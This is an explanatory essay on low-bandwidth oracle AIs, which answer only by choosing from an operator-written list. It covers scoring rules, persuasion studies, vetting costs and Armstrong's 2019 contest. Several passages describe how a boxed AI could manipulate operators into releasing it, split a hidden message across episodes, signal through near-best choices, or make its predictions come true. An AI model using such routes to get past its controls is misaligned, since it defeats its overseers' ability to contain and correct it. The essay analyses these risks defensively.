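# Writing the answer options for an AI that may only choose from a list

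## Why would anyone let an AI answer only from a fixed list?

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. A low-bandwidth oracle is a stricter version that must pick each answer from a fixed and fairly small list. Its operators pose the question, write the permitted answers in advance, read the AI's choice and act on it.

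The proposal comes from researchers who worry about a very capable AI whose aims may differ from its makers'. Pablo's *Oracle AI*, a short entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively credits the oracle idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom examined it at length with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), which later work regularly cites.

A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives reasons for preferring an oracle to an AI that acts. Physical confinement rules out many clever means of escape, especially those that need a factory or a laboratory. An oracle is also easier to specify. Communists, libertarians and religious groups would each want to put their own values into an AI that acts in the world, but all of them could accept roughly the same description of a safe oracle, one that stays in its box and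 answers accurately. "Accurately" has to mean more than "truthfully", though, since a true answer can still mislead by what it leaves out.

Recent work still builds on this idea. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives as one example a non-agentic oracle that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025.

### How an answer can do harm

An oracle cannot act on the world directly, so the main risk is its influence on the people who follow its answers. A sufficiently persuasive answer could lead them to give the AI more access or carry out a plan they do not understand. The companion paper compares a capable oracle to a committee of very convincing people working together at high speed. Such a committee could promise an end to disease, play one operator off against another, or hand over a useful piece of technology with a hidden flaw.

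The paper's evidence for this is slight. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in text conversations with five volunteer gatekeepers, who would earn $10 if they kept him in. Three of them let him out, but five informal trials with one person playing the AI show little more than that this can happen.

Studies of language models have since provided better evidence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models shifted political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The debaters had chosen the issues and had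 paid time to research them. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked with an AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had had a neutral chat, while those who had talked with a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

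The researchers instructed these models to persuade, so the experiments show how well the models can do it, but not whether they would try without being told to. Most of the effect on opinions also wore off. Among people the team contacted again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This gives an oracle's operators only limited reassurance, because a person can act on a bad answer within minutes.

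An AI can also gain influence slowly, through repeated use. Oberman models a person who follows the AI's advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. ε rises with messages that build reliance and falls back with disuse. In his example, a driver stops checking driving directions because they are usually right, and a year later could not find the way alone. A safety check that measures ε on the first day therefore sets no useful limit on how much control a person may eventually lose, because the conversation keeps changing ε.

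An answer can do damage even when the AI is trying to help. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study an oracle whose advice both a defender and an attacker can read. They prove that, in a broad class of zero-sum games, advice that always lets the defender work out her best strategy also lets an attacker of at least equal computing ability work out his. A short list does not directly change who can read the answer, but it gives the operators a chance to consider unwelcome readers before the AI answers.

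### Yes, no or undetermined

If the danger lies in what the AI can write, an obvious remedy is to let it write less. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered limiting the oracle's answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". According to the companion paper, an AI that can send only one of these words at a time will need much more time to manipulate anyone, because flattery, threats and arguments all require longer messages.

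The same passage lists several limitations. Every further question gives the AI another chance to pass on part of a hidden message. Richer answers, such as the first three figures of a probability estimate, raise the risk per question, but they may also save follow-up questions, so the total risk does not necessarily grow. Three words are enough to influence human affairs if the questions are important and people believe the answers. The output limit was therefore treated as one precaution among many, along with physical confinement and resetting the AI after each run.

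### How much an answer can carry

Information theory can quantify "less". Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treats a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and measures its information by the logarithm of the size of that set. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂(*n*) bits.

A choice between two options, such as "yes" and "no", carries one bit of information. A choice among eight carries three bits, because halving the list three times leaves one option. With 1,024 options, the choice carries ten bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The oracle with three permitted words sends about 1.6 bits per answer, and a probability given to three figures, which allows about a thousand different replies, carries almost ten. These are maximums, reached only when every option is equally likely. An answer that the operators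 could have predicted gives them less information.

Doubling the number of options doubles the writing and checking but adds exactly one bit to what an answer can convey, because that amount grows with the logarithm of the number of options.

A 500-word page of ordinary prose carries roughly 3,000 bits of information, far more than a choice from a fixed list. The page has about 3,000 characters, and Shannon estimated that printed English carries about one bit per character. Modern language models give a similar figure. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats per token, which is also about one bit per character, since a nat is 1.44 bits and a token is a fragment of three or four characters. The figure varies with the text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that characters slowly become more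 predictable as the text before them lengthens, up to some 10,000 characters, and that poems are harder to predict than web pages. An AI willing to write odd English could convey more than 3,000 bits in a page.

An AI choosing from a list of 1,024 options would have to answer 300 questions to send 3,000 bits. If its only options were "yes", "no" and "undetermined", it would have to answer nearly 1,900. A list with an entry for every plausible page would need about 2³⁰⁰⁰ entries, a number more than 900 digits long.

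Some evidence suggests that a persuasive AI fills the extra room with claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared conversations with a fixed 200-word message. The conversations were 41% more persuasive for one model and 52% more for another, though the message alone still shifted opinions by about seven points. Across the persuasion strategies they tried, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change.

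The 2026 experiments came closer to testing an output limit itself. The researchers held a model to replies of about 55 words, sent at human writing speed, where it would normally write 294 words in under a second. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the model lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it. Because the restriction changed length and speed together, we can't tell which mattered more. The restricted model still matched those debaters, who moved opinion by almost ten points, so replies of about 55 words are evidently long enough to persuade people. Limiting a model to a list is much more restrictive, because the operators write every claim, argument and phrase it can use.

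Shannon deliberately set the meaning of messages aside, so a count of bits doesn't measure what is at stake in them. If the question is whether to shut down a reactor, one wrong bit can be a catastrophe. Limiting the AI to a few bits restricts its freedom to tailor a message to its reader, but any further protection has to come from the content of the options.

### An AI that chooses from a list

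In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) turned the output limit into a specific design. They begin with the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an ordinary oracle could write at least one answer, *e*, that would eventually get it released from its box, and that release would bring it more reward than anything else it could obtain. An oracle clever enough to find *e* will then give *e* as its answer to any question.

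The assumption is deliberately harsh. Nobody knew how capable such systems would become or how easily they would fool people. The two authors reasoned that a design that holds up against an arbitrarily intelligent AI trying to escape will also hold up against a milder one. They also did not count on catching the AI in a lie or appealing to its conscience.

The low-bandwidth oracle is one of their two proposed solutions. (The other, the counterfactual oracle, may write at length but is rewarded only when no one reads its answer.) The operators draw up an option set *L* = {*l*₁, *l*₂, …, *l*ₙ} that they believe contains no harmful answer, and the AI must return one member of it. The AI would still do better by sending *e*, but *e* is not in *L*, so its best choice is the permitted option that scores highest under a rule the operators fixed in advance.

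The safety argument has three premises: the AI affects the world only through its answer, its answer is always a member of *L*, and no member of *L* leads to its release. It follows that the AI is not released. The great attraction of the design is that this argument doesn't depend on the AI's goals or intelligence, since a cleverer AI has no additional options. But the argument fails if any premise is false, and the important one, that *L* is harmless, is a judgement made by people. Armstrong and O'Rourke vary in how firmly they state it. In one place they write that the operators have "ensured" that the list is safe, and in another that its members are "known or strongly suspected" to be safe.

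Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that operators who want to permit fairly general answers could estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and allow only messages shorter than that. But nobody knows this length, and a cautious guess leaves few possible answers. Suppose the operators trust nothing longer than five bits, which gives them 32 options, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits of the answer and a second oracle for the other five, since 32 × 32 = 1,024. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this unless the operators can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second. Otherwise each oracle could supply half of a message that is harmful only when the halves are combined.

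The other approach is to read every option and ask what would happen if the AI chose it. This is feasible for a list of 32 options but tedious for 1,024. It also covers harms that the formal model ignores, since the model's only bad outcome is the AI's release. For example, a patient may be worse off if the AI recommends the second-best of eight medical treatments, even though the AI has not been released.

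Oberman's worry about reliance also partly applies to a fixed list. He shows that a person who defers more always gives the AI more power, but this result assumes the AI can recommend anything the person could do, which a short list usually doesn't allow. A list also contains no flattery unless somebody put it there. But a run of good choices could still lead operators to stop checking, much as the driver stopped looking at the map.

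How much the operators have to write depends on the question. Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples require little writing because the options already exist. If the question is which company's shares will do best next week, the stock exchange publishes the list, and if it is which research project to fund, the applicants have sent in their proposals. A question about how to treat a new disease has no ready-made list, so the operators have to think of the candidate treatments, word them and check each one. If none of them thinks of the treatment that works, the AI cannot name it, even if it could have described it perfectly in free text.

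## What must the operators supply before the AI can answer?

Suppose the doctors treating that new disease have thought of eight candidate treatments and want a low-bandwidth oracle to choose between them. Eight names are not enough for it to work with. The operators have six jobs to do, most of them before the oracle answers:

1. Pose the question, which means deciding which patients it concerns and what counts as a good result.
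2. Write the option set *L*, here the eight treatments and their doses.
3. Vet each option for danger.
4. Fix the score, which is the rule that turns a result into a reward, and the date on which they will settle it.
5. Commit to acting on the answer, if they can only learn the result by doing so.
6. End the episode by paying the score, so that the oracle has nothing further to gain.

The score can cause as much trouble as the list of answers, because it determines what the oracle optimizes for.

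### The list and the score define the question

Armstrong set out much of this work in his solo paper, *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which covers the same two designs as his paper with O'Rourke. The operators don't strictly need to put their question into words, because the list of allowed answers and the score that determines which answer earns the highest reward together define it.

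His example is again the list of companies on the stock exchange. Let *r*(*o*) be the rank of the chosen company's shares at the end of the year, with 1 for the best performer, and let |*L*| be the number of companies on the list. The oracle's score is then

R(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1).

Armstrong also offers a starker rule, R(*o*) = 1/*r*(*o*), for operators who care mainly about finding the winner. With five companies, the two rules pay as follows:

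| Final rank of the chosen company | (5 − r)/4 | 1/r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 |

The choice of rule can change the answer. Suppose one company is certain to finish second, while another is equally likely to finish first or last. Under the first rule, the steady company scores 0.75 and the risky one averages 0.5, so the oracle names the steady one. Under the second rule, the steady company scores 0.5 and the risky one averages 0.6, so the oracle names the risky one. The operators have asked two different questions, even though the list and the wording ("which shares will do best?") are the same.

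Operators can send the oracle a message that explains the score. Armstrong points out that a sufficiently skilled oracle could also work out the score from what it knows about the operators, which would let them pursue goals they can recognise but not define. However, the oracle will then aim for whatever the operators will reward, even if they reward it by mistake.

### Paying for results

The doctors might also want the oracle to predict how well its chosen treatment will work. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* why rewarding the oracle for an accurate prediction backfires. They consider the Brier score, a standard reward for honest forecasts, which equals twice the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast.

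If the best treatment leaves a patient cured, much better, slightly better or unchanged, each with probability ¼, an honest forecast scores 2 × ¼ − 4 × (¼)² = ¼. A useless treatment leaves every patient unchanged, so an honest forecast for it scores 2 − 1 = 1. An oracle that maximizes its score will recommend the useless treatment, because its result is easy to predict.

The remedy is to pay the adviser a share of the result, as a firm might pay a consultant in its own stock. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any rule that reliably elicits the best recommendation amounts to giving or selling the adviser such shares. Selling them at a range of prices also reveals how good the adviser expects the result to be, since it will buy only at prices below what it expects a share to be worth. No such rule can also reward the adviser for accuracy in the rest of its forecast, such as the chance of a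 particular side effect.

Operators could also ask for a forecast for every option and pick the best. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give an example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees with the wind forecast but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. The company pays experts for improving the forecast of whichever option it chooses. If the expert is honest, the company builds wind and the expert earns nothing, because the wind forecast was already correct. If the expert claims that wind is hopeless, the company builds solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

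To reward honesty, the company would have to give every option some chance of being picked, including ones it believes are bad. Doctors could hardly do that with eight treatments. Chen and colleagues show that if the company instead asks one expert for a recommendation and pays the expert a percentage of the profit, it can follow the advice every time. This method fits the low-bandwidth oracle well, but like Armstrong's design, it assumes that the adviser cares only about its pay.

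Whether the operators must commit to following the answer depends on what they can observe. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) explains that ordinary scoring breaks down when people always follow the advice and see only the result of the action they took, because the advice then determines which result they can check it against. If some outside outcome shows what each option would have been worth, the operators can score a recommendation whether or not they follow it. Share prices show this without the operators buying anything, because the exchange publishes every company's result. The doctors will see only the result of the treatment they give, so they have to give the one the oracle chose.

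### Funding a project on the oracle's advice

Research funding is a harder case because nobody publishes a ranking at the end of the year. Armstrong imagines a list of a thousand proposed projects, from which the oracle names one. The operators draw another at random from the list, fund both, and reward the oracle if its project does better. In a later version, the list has a million AI safety projects, and judges compare the two teams after a year.

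The judges compare the oracle's choice with a randomly drawn project. If they saw only the oracle's choice, they would have to decide whether it had done well for a project of its kind, with its funding, in a year like that one. The random project shares most of those circumstances. The oracle can't influence the draw, so it can't arrange for its choice to be compared with a weak project.

Armstrong's rule rewards wins of any size equally. Operators could instead have the judges score both projects out of 100 and base the reward on the difference. Suppose random projects score between 40 and 50, with an average of 45. A safe project is certain to score 55, so it always wins, by ten points on average. A risky project has a 40% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores 30. It wins only 40% of the time, but its average score is 58, which is 13 points above the random average. An oracle rewarded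 for winning will choose the safe project, while one rewarded according to the difference will choose the risky one. A funder hoping for breakthroughs should therefore base the reward on the difference.

People still make most of the judgements. They decide which proposals to admit, whether a year is long enough to judge them, and whether the advice justifies spending half the budget on a project drawn at random. Someone also has to vet the list. At ten minutes a proposal, one person would need about four working weeks for a thousand proposals and some 80 years for a million.

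Above all, people must decide what "better" means. Armstrong allows this judgement to be entirely subjective, which greatly widens the range of questions an oracle can answer. But the oracle is then predicting what the judges will think. If a polished final report easily impresses them, the highest-scoring answer is the team that writes one.

The judges may also favour a project because they know the oracle chose it. One entrant in a contest Armstrong ran in 2019 suggested a way to avoid this. An oracle ranks a million possible experiments, and a program keeps the ranking hidden while it draws three at random. The operators carry out those three, and independent experts rank the results. The program reveals how the oracle ordered the three, along with the oracle's top ten from the whole list, only after the experts have finished.

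This blinds the judges but has two weaknesses. An unordered choice of ten from a million can carry nearly 180 bits, compared with 20 for a single choice. The three experiments will include one of the ten favourites only about three times in 100,000, so the oracle's score hardly depends on the part of its answer that people most want to use.

Language models can already do a modest version of this task. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 ideas for changing machine-learning programs and asked five models to predict each one's effect. The predictions of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for about half of the variation in results. The researchers estimate that its top-ranked idea would bring, on average, about 70% of the gain of the truly best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea, which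 is also the expected result of drawing a project at random. All five models underestimated large effects, but this matters little when the AI only has to choose, because the choice depends only on the order of the ideas. The operators' side of the work was unusually easy, though, because each idea's result was a test score that a computer could calculate, and few research funders have a comparable measure.

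### Answers that make themselves true

An oracle can earn a high score by changing the result instead of foreseeing it. Armstrong guards against this with a condition he calls "top answer preserving". Take the option with the highest expected score if the oracle gives no answer at all. Then work out each option's expected score again, this time supposing that the oracle has named that option. The question is top answer preserving if the same option comes first both times:

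argmax E[R(*o*) | no answer] = argmax E[R(*o*) | the answer is *o*],

where "argmax" means the member of *L* that makes the quantity largest.

A stock prediction can easily fail this test. Suppose the oracle scores 1 if the company it names has the largest share price rise that month, and 0 otherwise. With no announcement, a large company, A, has a 40% chance of coming first, and a small, rarely traded company, E, has a 5% chance. But the operators run a big investment fund and buy shares in whichever company the oracle names. Their purchases barely move A's price, so naming A raises its chance only to 42%. The same money raises E's price sharply, so naming E raises its chance to 90%. The oracle therefore names E. When E comes first, the operators conclude that the oracle is an excellent forecaster, although their own purchases probably caused the result.

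Armstrong built a toy version with a small neural network that had to pick the most profitable of 14 companies. In one condition, naming a company raised its profit by 10 for half the companies and lowered it by 10 for the rest. The correct answer was then usually the most profitable of the companies that gained from being named, even when another would have earned more if the network had said nothing. Training rewarded the network for taking its own influence into account, so this required no wish to manipulate anyone.

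Economists and philosophers have argued about self-fulfilling predictions since the 1920s. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) reviews that debate and points out that a question often has several answers that would each come true if announced. A predictor scored on what happens can then pick whichever it prefers. For example, if any of a dozen small companies would come first once named, the predictor can name any of the dozen.

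People can also make a prediction come true when no money is involved. In an experiment with 201 participants, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) found that people who repeatedly saw an AI's predictions of their behaviour adapted to them, so even arbitrary predictions became more accurate. Anyone judging the AI only by its record would have thought it was good at predicting.

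The operators of the stock oracle have some simple remedies. They can invest too little to move the price, keep the answer secret until they have scored it, or score the company on its sales instead of its share price. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes a more elaborate remedy, a zero-sum competition between two predictors.

The condition suits forecasts better than decisions. Doctors who ask which treatment to give want the answer to change what happens, because they will give the patient the treatment it selects. They need to exclude influence by other routes, such as nurses watching a patient more closely because an AI picked the drug. In the funding example, a project might do better because good researchers want to join the team the oracle chose.

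### Ending the episode

Both of Armstrong's designs assume that the oracle optimizes only its score in the current episode. If it also optimized its scores in later episodes, it could split a harmful message across several of them. The operators therefore settle each score before they ask the next question, so if an answer takes a year to score, the oracle can't take another question during that year. They can shorten the episode by scoring an early sign of success, but then the oracle will choose whatever looks best early. For example, a treatment that shrinks a tumour within a month may not improve survival.

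Armstrong also considers an oracle that cares very slightly about the future. He advises making any departure from the best answer lower its score substantially, by using short lists and questions whose best answer is clear, can be checked later and has no close rivals. The size of the loss also depends on the scoring rule. On a list of five companies, (|*L*| − *r*)/(|*L*| − 1) takes away a quarter of the maximum score when the oracle names the second-best company. On a list of a thousand it takes away about a thousandth, so the oracle could use that answer to send a signal and lose almost nothing. The rule 1/*r* takes away half in both cases. A thousand research proposals of similar quality are a bad list by this standard, whatever the rule, because many of them will have almost the same expected score.

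### A contest for good questions

Armstrong's 2019 forum post *Contest* offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to put to either of his two oracle designs. After seeing the first entries, he added a reminder that entrants must decide how long each episode lasts and how to calculate the outcome by its end.

*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) announced two joint winners of the $350 prize for low-bandwidth questions. One was William_S, for the entry "Plan Criticism". The operators start with a plan for building a safe AI and list possible lines of thought about what might be wrong with it. The oracle picks one, and the operators pick another at random. They spend a fixed time thinking about both and reward the oracle if its choice proves more useful. This is the funding example with thinking time in place of money. It is safe because the oracle can only direct people's attention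 to a worry they had already written down, but this also means it can't point out a flaw that nobody listed.

The other winner was Wei Dai, for an entry on predicting crime. The oracle names a place on Earth and somewhere to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. The police search it and, if they find enough evidence, carry out a more intrusive search of whoever it implicates. The score depends on how serious the crime turns out to be. The entry has a clear score, but its list is enormous. If the map is divided into ten-metre squares, with ten places to look in each, the answer can carry about 45 bits. Nobody could vet that list one option at a time, and it would include military bases and the homes of opposition politicians. (Generating a list mechanically like this saves a great deal of writing, and a later section takes it up.)

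Wei Dai also submitted "Consequentialist", an entry he said "kind of subsumes" his other low-bandwidth ideas. The operators write a list of courses of action, and the oracle picks the one with the best consequences. The operators carry it out, wait, and have judges score the results. The entry is only a few lines long and leaves nearly all the work to the operators, who have to think of the actions, make sure each is safe, choose the judges and decide how long to wait.

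A commenter described a case in which a hostile AI is about to emerge elsewhere and one of the listed actions would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle the maximum score after taking over, the oracle scores highest by recommending a different action. Each action might look harmless when the operators vet it, yet choosing the wrong one would be disastrous. The operators therefore have to protect the scoring process as well as the list.

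Many entries did not supply everything the AI would need. One person submitted a dozen questions, including "Which global risk is neglected?" and how to win the prize, and gave several of them a 100-word limit instead of a list of answers. Armstrong replied that a low-bandwidth oracle could answer none of them. Another entrant asked what explains the apparent absence of aliens and suggested some options, but gave no date by which anyone would know the answer. Someone else asked what was most likely to kill him in the next ten years and listed disease, accident, murder and "other". He gave no scoring rule, and the obvious one could be applied only after his death.

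A yes-or-no question can fail in the same way. One entry asked whether to release an AI that its makers believed to be safe. Another participant objected that there was no obvious way to reward a correct answer. An AI could behave well enough to earn the oracle its reward and still be dangerous.

In *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs*, Armstrong (2019) complained that some entrants clearly hadn't understood the designs, and told them that every question needs an automated way of checking the answer. He did not hold the low-bandwidth entries to this requirement. "Plan Criticism" depends on people judging which line of thought was more useful, and his own funding example depends on a panel's opinion. One of his sample questions is also unclear about timing, because it asks which company will gain most over a week but ranks the companies at the end of the month.

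The contest is only informal evidence of how hard the task is. The prizes were small, the entrants were volunteers on a forum, and some may have spent only a few minutes on their entries. Still, they were interested in AI safety, and several left out the list or the score even though the rules required both.

Forecasting platforms provide firmer evidence about scoring. Their staff write questions with fixed answers and precise rules for settling them, but still have to cancel some because the rules don't work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the cancellation rate at about 8% for Metaculus, a leading platform, and about 4% for questions that the paper's own AI system wrote and filtered. An expert who checked 100 of the AI-written questions found three that needed cancelling. In two cases the source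 named in the question did not publish the necessary data, and in the third a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. Careful checking took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. All of these questions were due to settle within about three months, and none required anyone to decide whether a research project had been worth funding.

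## How much can a good choice add to a list that people wrote?

Even if the operators have a clear question, a vetted list and a score that rewards the right result, the oracle can only choose one of their own ideas. Its choice can still help them, because they may have put a good option on the list without knowing which one it is.

### The ceiling

The argument that the operators' foresight limits the oracle has three premises:

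1. The oracle can only choose a member of *L*.
2. No choice from *L* can be better than the best member of *L*.
3. People wrote every member of *L*.

So the result cannot be better than the best option people thought of. If the best of the doctors' eight treatments cures 50% of patients, and a ninth that nobody thought of would cure 90%, even the most intelligent oracle can do no better than a 50% cure rate.

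The argument is valid, and its premises are hard to dispute. The design confines the oracle to *L*, and the claim about the best member is true by definition. A choice might prompt a new idea, as when doctors learn that the oracle chose an old antibiotic and then think of a better one, but the new idea still comes from people. The weakest premise is that people wrote every option, because operators can also generate options mechanically, as in the contest entry that divided the Earth into squares.

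An oracle can be useful even when it only chooses from a list that people wrote, because those people may not know which option is best. Suppose doctors list eight treatments that cure 40% of patients on average. One of them cures 50%, but the doctors don't know which. If they would otherwise have chosen blindly and the oracle picks the best treatment, the expected cure rate rises by ten percentage points without the oracle suggesting anything new. The oracle can't do better than the best option on the list, but that option may be much better than the one the operators would have chosen.

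The ceiling doesn't matter when the operators can list every possible answer without any insight. If they ask whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the options "true" and "false" cover every possibility. A list of every company on the stock exchange is also complete. The ceiling does matter for questions such as how to treat a disease, where nobody knows what a complete list would contain.

### What a good choice is worth

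The selection gain is how much better the chosen option is than one picked at random from the same list. In a simple model where the quality of the options follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the gain grows with the length of the list. About two-thirds of the options lie within one standard deviation of the average. A perfect oracle gains 0.56 standard deviations on average with two options and 1.54 with ten.

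An oracle that judges quality imperfectly gets only a fraction of this. The fraction equals the correlation between its estimates and the true quality, which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for useless ones. The option with the highest estimate usually owes some of its lead to error, so its true quality is closer to the average than it looks. Bansal and colleagues used this model to work out what their five language models would gain by choosing between ideas for machine-learning experiments. The best model's correlation was 0.7 and the worst model's was 0.36. Applied to lists of different lengths, those figures give these average gains:

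| Options on the list | Perfect oracle | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 1.17 |

A perfect oracle with ten options does better than the weakest of these models would with a thousand. An oracle with a correlation of 0.7 would need about 44 options to gain as much as a perfect one gains from ten.

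The gain from a good choice depends on how much the options differ. If the cure rates of possible treatments average 40% with a standard deviation of seven percentage points, the best of eight will cure about 50% of patients on average, and the one chosen by an oracle whose estimates have a correlation of 0.7 with the true cure rates will cure about 47%. If the standard deviation is only one point, even a perfect choice adds less than two points on average.

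The score also affects the correlation, because the oracle picks the option it predicts will score highest. If judges' ratings of research projects have a correlation of only 0.6 with the projects' real worth, an oracle that predicts the ratings perfectly gets only 60% of the possible gain. A more intelligent oracle can't make up for this, so some operators would do better to improve the score than to lengthen the list.

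The normal distribution understates the value of a long list when a few options are far better than the rest. Suppose one research project in a hundred is a breakthrough worth 100 points and the others are worth nothing. A random project is then worth one point on average. A list of ten has about a 10% chance of containing a breakthrough, so a perfect oracle's choice from it is worth about 10 points. For a list of a hundred, the chance is about 63% and the choice is worth about 63 points. A funder who thinks breakthroughs are this rare and valuable has good reason to write a long list.

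### How well AI chooses between human proposals

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI can choose between ideas that people wrote. They took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, removed the results and asked a model which method had done better on a set of standard tests. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea was too recent for the model to have seen in training. They counted an answer as wrong if the model changed it when the two ideas swapped places.

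GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was right about 51% of the time, no better than a coin toss. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, it was right 77% of the time. In the normal model, an oracle whose estimates have correlation ρ with true quality picks the better of two options with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, so 77% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75 and a gain of 0.42 standard deviations out of a possible 0.56.

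Operators should probably expect less than this. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, and often one was a new method and the other an older method that the new one was meant to beat. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy did not depend on which idea was newer, but they could not rule out that the model relied on other superficial clues. They also tried 33 pairs that each compared an unpublished idea, from either a researcher or an AI, with an existing method. The system got 21 right, or 64%, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

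Selection gain compares the oracle with a random draw, but operators without an oracle would presumably use their own judgement, which may be surprisingly poor. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs from their own areas of language research. Five researchers judged each pair, spending more than 45 minutes on it in total. Their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs, and the AI system was right on 29. The difference is small, and luck could explain a good part of it. Still, if experts choose no better than chance, the AI's gain over a random draw is also a gain over the experts.

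The skill does not carry over easily to new subjects. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on pairs of ideas from public rankings of language-processing methods. It reached 77% accuracy on new pairs of the same kind, compared with 61% for GPT-5 without special training. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, none of the models they tested got above 50%. These scores slightly understate what the models could achieve in use, since operators could toss a coin whenever a model contradicted itself. Even so, a doctor facing a new disease has no record of thousands of past outcomes on which to train a model.

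Newer models may not need such training. The best model that Bansal and colleagues tested reached its correlation of 0.7 without special preparation. But their test was easier than the operators' task in two ways. The models saw the program code for each change as well as a description of the idea. The ideas also came from AI models that the researchers had asked half of the time to improve the result and half of the time to worsen it. Operators would list only ideas that somebody hoped would work, and the differences between those are harder to predict.

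The same model can also judge one question very well and another poorly. GPT-6 Astra's predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in results on one of the eight tasks and only 2% on another. Under the normal model, it would get 90% of the possible gain on the first task and 14% on the second. An average over many tasks is therefore a poor guide to how far operators can trust the oracle on their own task.

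An oracle would be more useful if it could indicate when its choice was reliable. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 language models and a group of human experts could predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and the experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on experiments they thought nobody could predict to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated an experiment. Models have improved since then, and most of these questions did not ask anyone to choose between proposals. Even so, operators should check an oracle's confidence against its record before using that confidence to decide when to overrule an expert.

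### What a longer list costs

Vetting time grows in proportion to the number of options, but the gain from selection grows much more slowly. A list of a thousand takes a hundred times as long to vet as a list of ten, but a perfect oracle's gain only roughly doubles. The eleventh option adds about 0.05 standard deviations to the gain, and the 101st adds about 0.004. Armstrong's list of a million projects would offer a gain of about 4.9 standard deviations, only about 1.5 times the gain from a list of a thousand.

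A longer list also gives the operators more chances to miss a harmful option. If each option still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful after vetting, and these chances are independent, the probability that a list of *n* options contains at least one harmful option is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 1% for ten options, 10% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand.

Whether such an option does damage depends on how the oracle chooses. An oracle that chooses at random, or by some quality unrelated to the danger, picks a harmful option one time in a thousand, however long the list is. A hostile oracle picks a harmful option whenever the list contains one, which happens 63% of the time with a thousand options.

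To bring that figure down to 1%, the operators would have to reduce the chance of missing a danger in each option from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. They would presumably have to spend longer on each option, so the total work would grow faster than the list. A list of ten offers nearly half the gain of a list of a thousand, with about a sixtieth of the risk. Operators who seriously suspect the oracle is hostile therefore have a strong reason to keep the list short.

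The assumption of independence matters because similar options tend to share flaws. If the list consists of a thousand doses and schedules of one drug, a mistake about the drug could make hundreds of them dangerous. Shared flaws make the list less likely than the formula implies to contain harmful options, but if there are any, there may be many, and even an oracle with no hostile intentions could easily pick one.

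### An oracle that only proves theorems

Operators would need to trust the oracle less if a machine could check its answers. Yudkowsky explores this idea in an unfinished dialogue, *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to go wrong. She proposes sealing it in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and then limiting its answers to a few bits. She suggests asking it which of two policies would be better for getting the world safely through the development of AI. Bob objects that a hostile AI could use even that choice to steer the future towards other hostile AIs.

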